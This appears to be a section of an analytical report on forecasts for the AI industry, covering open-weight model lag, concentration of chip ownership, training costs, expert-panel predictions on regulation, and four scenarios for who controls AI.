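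Nathan Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) lists predictions without probabilities. He expects American closed developers to draw clearly ahead, partly because they can learn from the work that customers do in their products. He also expects Chinese publishers of open weights to run into funding trouble, possibly before the end of 2026, but thinks open-weight models will still gain ground in repetitive automated work, where one good-enough model does the same task each time. The surge of agents on OpenRouter fits that last prediction.

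The most detailed forecast of concentration among those who use the chips is Dean's (2025) *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. Dean expects each of the largest two or three AI companies to use 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2027. The leader's share would grow 1.5-fold a year from about 5 per cent at the end of 2024, which implies 7.5 per cent at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI was using just under 9 per cent by then, so the forecast has been slightly too low so far.

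Dean did not expect ownership to become more concentrated. In the forecast for 2027, Microsoft, Google and Amazon own 18 per cent each, Meta and xAI 9 per cent each, and the leading AI company 6 per cent. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,200, close to today's level. The forecast for Google already looks doubtful, because it had Google's share falling from 21 per cent, and Epoch AI put the share at about 25 per cent at the end of 2025.

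Dean also forecast that a chip as powerful as an H100 would cost its owner $25,000 in 2025, $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027, but did not forecast the cost of tokens. Rents for H100s rose in 2026. The rise does not refute the forecast, which is about newly made chips, but a shortage can evidently raise what customers pay even as production gets cheaper.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, expects access to AI to grow steadily. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts, who expected AI to assist 18 per cent of American work hours in 2030. The panel's late-2025 survey also asked when three companies with five or fewer full-time staff would each be worth at least $10 billion. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance of this by the end of 2027 and even odds by the end of 2032. Such companies would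 be good evidence that cheap AI lets newcomers build valuable businesses, although they might all be renting AI from the same few suppliers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent LEAP forecasts about regulation. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of this happening by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because both models were already on sale, so these forecasts do not cover governments taking a model away from customers after its release.

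The panel's median expert also saw roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected no change.

### Four outcomes and their signs

A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if something else happens first. Alexander lists such forecasts among the problems AI forecasters have yet to master, and there is little reason to think people are good at them either. The four outcomes below are therefore more useful for interpreting new data than for betting. The thresholds are rough judgements.

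| | Lag of open-weight models | Chip ownership | Training cost as a share of a leader's revenue | Rules on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, scarce chips | Under six months, on private tests too | A few owners with high margins | High, because price cuts shrink revenue | Few |
| A few leading sellers | Steady or longer, and customers pay for the difference | A few owners, with developers among them | Low, but no new rivals arrive | Few |
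| Restricted best models | Much longer from first private use than from release | Developers keep more capacity for their own research | Rises, because private use earns nothing | Approved lists, or limits before release |
| Dispersed control | Shrinks, including for models that run at home | Spreads as rents fall | Low, and new rivals arrive | Few, and open weights stay legal |
| Late 2026 | About three months on a public index, about eight on tests with private questions | Five companies own 71% | Below 58% at Anthropic | Approved lists, one American suspension |

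If open-weight models stay close behind the leading models, and customers find them good enough for long tasks, developers will struggle to charge more than the cost of running a model. Access would then be wide, and profit and bargaining power would move to whoever owns the chips, much as cheap bandwidth benefited companies with audiences. SemiAnalysis reported in August that this prospect was already causing alarm about the leading developers' margins. It also reported that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing twice as many tokens a day as OpenAI had been selling through its API at the end of March.

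If customers keep paying a premium for the best model, a few developers could keep most of the revenue even with cheap rivals three months behind. In the simple model of entry, once N equal firms fill the market, the fixed cost equals 1/N of each firm's revenue. The market has room for about four leaders if each spends a quarter of its revenue on training, and for ten if each spends a tenth. Anthropic's training spending was projected at 91 per cent of its revenue for 2025, and was below 58 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. If that share kept falling and no new rival entered, it would suggest that something other than cost was protecting the leaders, such as customers' habits or a lead in research.

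The third outcome depends more on decisions than on costs. Developers could keep their best models for themselves, or governments could decide who may buy them, while inference kept getting cheaper for everyone else. None of the six earlier technologies offers a close precedent. The clearest sign would be the delay between a developer first using a model and selling it, which outsiders can learn only if companies disclose it. LEAP's question about release would not cover this kind of restriction if companies chose it themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

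Control would disperse, as it did in personal computing, only if chip production caught up with demand and models that run on a home computer also became good enough for most work. Falling rents and a lasting drop in Nvidia's margin would be early signs. The benefits could still bypass whole countries. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, not counting smuggled chips, and Epoch AI found that their share had been falling. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of that capacity.

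The lag of open-weight models is a more reliable indicator when averaged over several months, as in Epoch AI's four-month figure for early 2026, than when measured on a single date. A lag that shrinks only on public benchmarks is a weak sign of dispersal.

Funding trouble may give an earlier warning than any benchmark. Lambert expects money problems at companies that publish open weights to affect their models three to nine months later. State of AI, a yearly review of the field and not OpenRouter's study of the same name, treats Reflection AI's first releases as a test of whether a venture-funded developer can survive by publishing frontier models. If such companies fail to raise money in the first half of 2027, the lag would probably start to lengthen before the spring of 2028.
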